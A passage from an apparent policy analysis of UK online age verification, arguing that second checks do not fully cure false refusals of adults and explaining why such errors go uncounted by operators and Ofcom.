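### Whether a second check cures a false refusal

Operators can argue that a false refusal is minor because the adult can take another check. Discord tells adults placed in the wrong age group that they "can fix it" by confirming their age. NIST's term for these refusals, "inconvenience", also suggests that they are minor.

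There are good reasons for this view. Most adults have photo ID, and British shoppers have shown it at the till for years. An adult who passes a second check loses a few minutes, but nobody can undo what a child has already seen. If nearly all refused adults did pass that check, a wide buffer would be an easy way to protect children.

Even with its legal powers, Ofcom could not establish whether nearly all of them pass. The results by method give some reason to doubt that they do. Of the people who completed a photo ID check, 27% were not identified as adults. Some of them were minors, but a 16-year-old gains little by submitting a document that shows their own date of birth. A fair number were probably adults with an expired document, a blurred image or a face that the software failed to match.

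The UK example assumed that the document check always works. If it failed 10% of the adults who tried it, the share of refused adults who stay excluded would rise from 25% to 32%.

The reply is most convincing for a service like Discord, where a refused adult keeps most features and can choose among several methods, some of which need no document. It is weak for an adult site whose only fallback is an identity document, because a refused visitor cannot use the site until they hand one over. It also leaves out the privacy risk of a second check. The 70,000 Discord users took a second check, and for many of them the lasting harm came from that check rather than the first.

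### Why these errors go uncounted

When someone leaves at an age check and doesn't come back, the site can't tell from its records whether they were an adult who gave up or a child whom the check correctly stopped, because it doesn't know their age. Many adults won't complain about being unable to watch pornography, because they would have to tell a company or a regulator that they had tried.

Operators may also know very little about the people they refuse. Nearly all the pornography services in Ofcom's sample bought their checks from outside suppliers, and some said they receive only minimal information about the result. This protects users' privacy, but a site may therefore be unable to tell whether a person who failed a face check later passed with a document.

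Some measures also leave out refusals. If a website counted only confident errors, as Athar and colleagues did in India, its figures would omit adults who left at the document check.

Regulators mostly study children. Ofcom's report on age assurance draws on eight of its own research projects, six of which deal with children or their parents. The other two are the survey of people who use pornography and a long-running study of 20 people's media habits. This focus follows from the law, which exists to protect children. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consider whether costs to providers or privacy rules have held back age checks, but doesn't specifically require it to consider how many adults the checks turn away.

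Even the basic totals are incomplete. When asked how many people in the UK had verified their age to access content, Ofcom pointed to its sample of 19 pornography services and its survey.

Suppliers could already publish a minimum rate of false refusals by counting the people who fail a face check and then pass with a document. If they also counted the people who failed and never tried again, they would have an upper limit on the number of adults who gave up after a refusal.
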